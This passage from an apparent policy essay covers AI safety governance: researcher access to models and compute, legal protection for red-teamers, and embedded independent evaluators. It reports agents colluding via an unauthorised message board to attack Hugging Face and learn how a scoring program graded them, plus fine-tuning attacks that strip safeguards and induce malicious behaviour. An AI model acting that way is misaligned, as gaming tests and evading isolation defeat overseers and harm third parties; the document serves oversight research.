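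The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, prefers a conditional approach. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would encourage it to move resources to making further automation safer or to serving customers. This avoids costs that may prove unnecessary, but it depends on recognising the threshold in time.

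### Small companies and less careful rivals

Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million a year, and about 0.006% at one earning $32 billion. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by exempting small developers. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 covered only developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and put its heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act uses the same training threshold. Under a revenue threshold, a new company with billions from investors but few customers could train a dangerous model and escape the strictest rules.

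Differences between state laws are a more serious problem for smaller businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. His warning supports a single national standard, which could be strict or lax.

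A law also has an advantage over promises when companies fear less careful rivals, because it binds all of them at once. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies let each company relax or avoid some precautions depending on what its competitors do. The companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because doing so could break antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that existing exemptions give only partial protection and that companies may need new legislation.

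An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones. It argues that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models. Without that help, it estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Both estimates are uncertain, and a year would not be enough if safety research needs a decade.

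The objection is weaker against a safety minimum that does not reduce capability research. In Gan's customer-funded case, American companies would develop stronger models as fast as before. But they would have about 22% less compute for their customers, some of whom might switch to a foreign company not subject to the rule.

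## Giving outside researchers access to models and computing power

A law can make a frontier company spend more on safety research, but the company would still choose most of the questions and decide which results to publish. Outside researchers can choose their own questions and have no product to launch, but they usually can't access the strongest models, and many lack the chips to do much research on weaker ones.

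### What outside researchers can't study

A university group with few chips can't train a large model several times to compare training methods, or run a test often enough to catch rare behaviour. Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or at least a record of its internal activity. Companies that sell access to frontier models rarely share either.

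Researchers who have access only to released models can't warn of faults before launch or study models that a company has so far used only internally.

Testers also face a legal problem. Someone who tries to make a model give instructions for a weapon usually breaks the company's terms of use, and may lose her account or fear a lawsuit. This discourages the hostile testing that finds weaknesses in safeguards.

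Outside researchers who get either computing power or access to a model often still lack the other. They can't use funding for chips to get the parameters of a closed model, and even if they have the parameters of a very large model, they need enough chips to run it.

### The compute gap between universities and companies

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that teams made up entirely of industry researchers accounted for about 81% of large-scale model training in 2022. Even a project that used supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, had less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model. The paper attributes the gap between academia and industry mainly to a shortage of funding, but also to doctoral students' tendency to work alone or in small teams, which doesn't suit very large projects. The gap may be smaller in China, where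 government-sponsored laboratories get more support.

Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, who typically had between one and eight chips. Through good engineering, the team also reproduced a billion-parameter model in 72 chip-days (four chips for 18 days), compared with 192 for the original training (64 chips for three days).

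That kind of saving doesn't make it feasible to train a frontier model. Suppose a group has eight advanced chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take the group about 990 years.

However, safety researchers rarely need to train such a model. Many of their experiments need only a few chips and permission to use an existing model, so the gap in computing power matters less to them than the terms of access.

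### Five levels of access

| Level | What outsiders can study | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How a released model responds, including to attacks | Bad publicity, and users who copy the attacks |
| Free credits | The same, with more trials | The cost of the credits, and subsidising misuse |
| Fine-tuning | How further training changes a model | Users who train away its safeguards |
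| Internal states | Whether activity inside a model reveals deception or hidden knowledge | Rivals who copy the model |
| Work inside the company | Unreleased models, training, incidents and decisions | Leaked trade secrets and unwelcome findings |

A researcher using the public interface often can't tell whether the model or the company's filters blocked a dangerous answer. The company may also replace the model before anyone can repeat the experiment.

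Credits let researchers run more trials, but not always enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that typically offer researchers about $1,000 in credits. If a task costs 10 cents, that pays for 10,000 tasks, a third of the number needed in the earlier example of rare deception.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. Some companies sell it as a service, and outsiders have used it for safety research. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also gave malicious advice and praised AI rule over humans in conversations unrelated to code. These results were useful warnings, and they also show why a company might hesitate to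 offer fine-tuning.

More detailed output can reveal part of a model. Carlini and colleagues (2024) used detailed probabilities from OpenAI's interface to reconstruct the final layer of two older models for under $20. A company can limit this risk by running an outsider's experiment on its own machines and returning only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project based at Northeastern University, works this way, but its models' parameters are already public.

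Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance could train its model to pass. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests that hide the questions from the developer. For a confidential biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute, so the technique need not add much delay.

### Public and shared compute

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Agencies and companies provide computing time, data and models, and researchers apply to use them. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026.

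The pilot started much smaller. Nvidia promised $30 million worth of technology and Microsoft $20 million worth of cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million worth of credits for research on safety, evaluations and the social effects of AI. The first call for proposals focused on safe and trustworthy AI, and the first 35 projects ranged from language-model safety to privacy. The pilot had supported more than 400 research teams by the summer of 2025, many of them in fields such as medicine and climate science.

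Britain's largest public machine for AI research is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. At the same assumed speed per chip as before, a team using all 5,448 of its chips could complete the 10^26-operation run in about a year and a half. No team gets the whole machine for that long, but it has more than enough capacity to retrain smaller models many times.

California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only once the legislature funds it. The law calls for a consortium to produce a plan by 1 January 2027.

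| Scheme | Size | Users | Amount for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot | At least $50 million promised by Nvidia and Microsoft | Over 400 teams by summer 2025 | No total; up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for safety and related topics |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | British researchers, including government | No public figure |
| CalCompute | Not built | None known | None known |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, plus up to £5 million of cloud computing | 60 projects | All of it |

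Only the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, is mainly for safety research. Its awards average £450,000, and most projects are too recent to have produced much. The general schemes don't seem to publish how much of their support goes to safety research, so it is unclear whether more public compute has led to more of it. A scheme could track its share with little effort by asking applicants whether their projects are safety research and publishing the totals.

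### Legal protection for people who test models

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing a model in good faith, as long as the testers follow rules for reporting what they find. A company could let universities or another independent body approve testers in advance, so that it couldn't shut out its critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

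Several companies already gave legal protection to people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into a company's servers. That protection didn't clearly cover someone who got a model to give dangerous advice. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous.

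Their follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that would pass each report to every developer affected. The centre matters because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others, and a tester may now have to report the same flaw several times under different rules.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a template in January 2026 for companies that want to protect good-faith AI research. No frontier company seems to have adopted everything in the 2024 proposal, which includes independent approval of accounts.

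Governments haven't filled the gap in legal protection for outside researchers. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety testing from the law against breaking digital locks, reasoning that testers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own services. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but doesn't extend that protection to outside researchers.

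A company might worry that attackers would pose as researchers. The proposals address this by protecting only people who follow the reporting rules and avoid causing harm. A careful attacker could still claim to be testing until caught, but the company could sue once the attacker used what they had found.

### How embedded evaluators got inside

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as Anthropic's first partner. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they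 should report it.

The right to publish was the hardest point to settle. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Both companies disputed this. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

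Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work under the new terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what was redacted.

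OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are shorter and narrower:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Some information off limits; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological section of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
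| Faculty | Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
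| Goodfire | OpenAI | Activity inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may give these evaluators unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, but only what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an employee said that a manager had ignored a warning and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

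thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR itself had written in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. By early December, no report from OpenAI's new assessments seems to have appeared.

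### What outside access has revealed

METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in shows what evaluators can learn from a company's internal records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's logs in August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The reviewers concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program graded them, rather than to steal the answers. If so, protecting the answers better wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack.

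Nobody could have learned this by testing a released model. But OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so the review doesn't show that the company would have hidden or missed the facts. The reviewers also spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. In that time, three people working eight-hour days and reading one item a minute would have read about 12% of the messages and files. The reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and one reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

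Outsiders have also found faults that companies' own staff had apparently missed. In March 2026, someone from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and METR reports similar results.

Evaluators have also disagreed with companies in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

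Readers often can't check such conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the heavily redacted 11-week study described earlier, METR could at least list which important evidence was missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the study was separate from the new embedded evaluations.

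By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although its contract let it veto the entire review. The review relied only on a report Anthropic had written, so it contained less confidential information. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because evaluators who see more confidential information will usually have more to leave out.

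### Whether outsiders can keep secrets

Every person with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks, and a small nonprofit can't spend as much on security as a frontier company. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

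Having evaluators work in the company's offices, on its computers, avoids much of this risk, but an evaluator could still remember a useful training method and take it to a rival. Companies have considered having their own staff watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working for two companies at once. Barring them is inconvenient because so few people can do the job. Having staff watch could do more harm, because an employee is less likely to admit a problem to an evaluator when a colleague is listening.

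### Whether evaluators are independent

A company might deny further access to an evaluator that angers it. METR's *Featured Research* explains that METR takes no payment for assessing risks, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their permission for access.

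Accenture has a different conflict of interest because Anthropic will pay for its work and the two already run a joint business group. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though it is much too large to depend on one customer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a company should be embedded there.

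*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the independence standard that METR and other evaluators use. The standard includes a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not about whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about the previous few years. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic was in job talks with the company. METR disclosed this, but could still correctly answer "No" to the standard's question about employment. Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, before Goodfire agreed to assess OpenAI.

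Evaluators funded by philanthropy can still have indirect financial ties to AI companies, because some donors hold shares in those companies. METR's critical reviews show that these ties don't always lead to favourable findings, but nobody can see which projects evaluators decided not to propose.

Companies can also put pressure on their own staff. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Employees who believe his account will tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

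An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

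AI evaluators could work under a similar system, in which a regulator assigns them and a levy on all frontier companies funds their work. Rechecking that work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure a chimney's smoke again, because two teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model is deceptive. It would also take more qualified evaluators than now exist.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

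Researchers could avoid most of these conflicts by studying open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can look at every internal state of a model, retrain it as they like and publish without asking anyone. Their results are also easier to repeat, because the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have.

Open models work well for many research questions. Betley and colleagues found that an open model fine-tuned on insecure code also became malicious in unrelated conversations, though less often than GPT-4o did. Other researchers then reproduced the effect in models small enough to run on a single chip and looked for its cause inside them, without needing any company's permission.

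Larger open models are harder to use because they need more memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A university would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, which is more than most of the academics in the 2024 survey had.

Open models also tend to lag behind the most advanced closed ones. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, and ChinaTalk estimates that those companies are six to seven months behind American ones. People could therefore be using a closed American model with a new danger for half a year before outside researchers can examine the internals of a comparable model. Researchers who download a model still don't get the developer's incident logs, its monitoring system or the warnings its staff gave before launch. METR needed OpenAI's records to learn how 700 agents came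 to attack Hugging Face.
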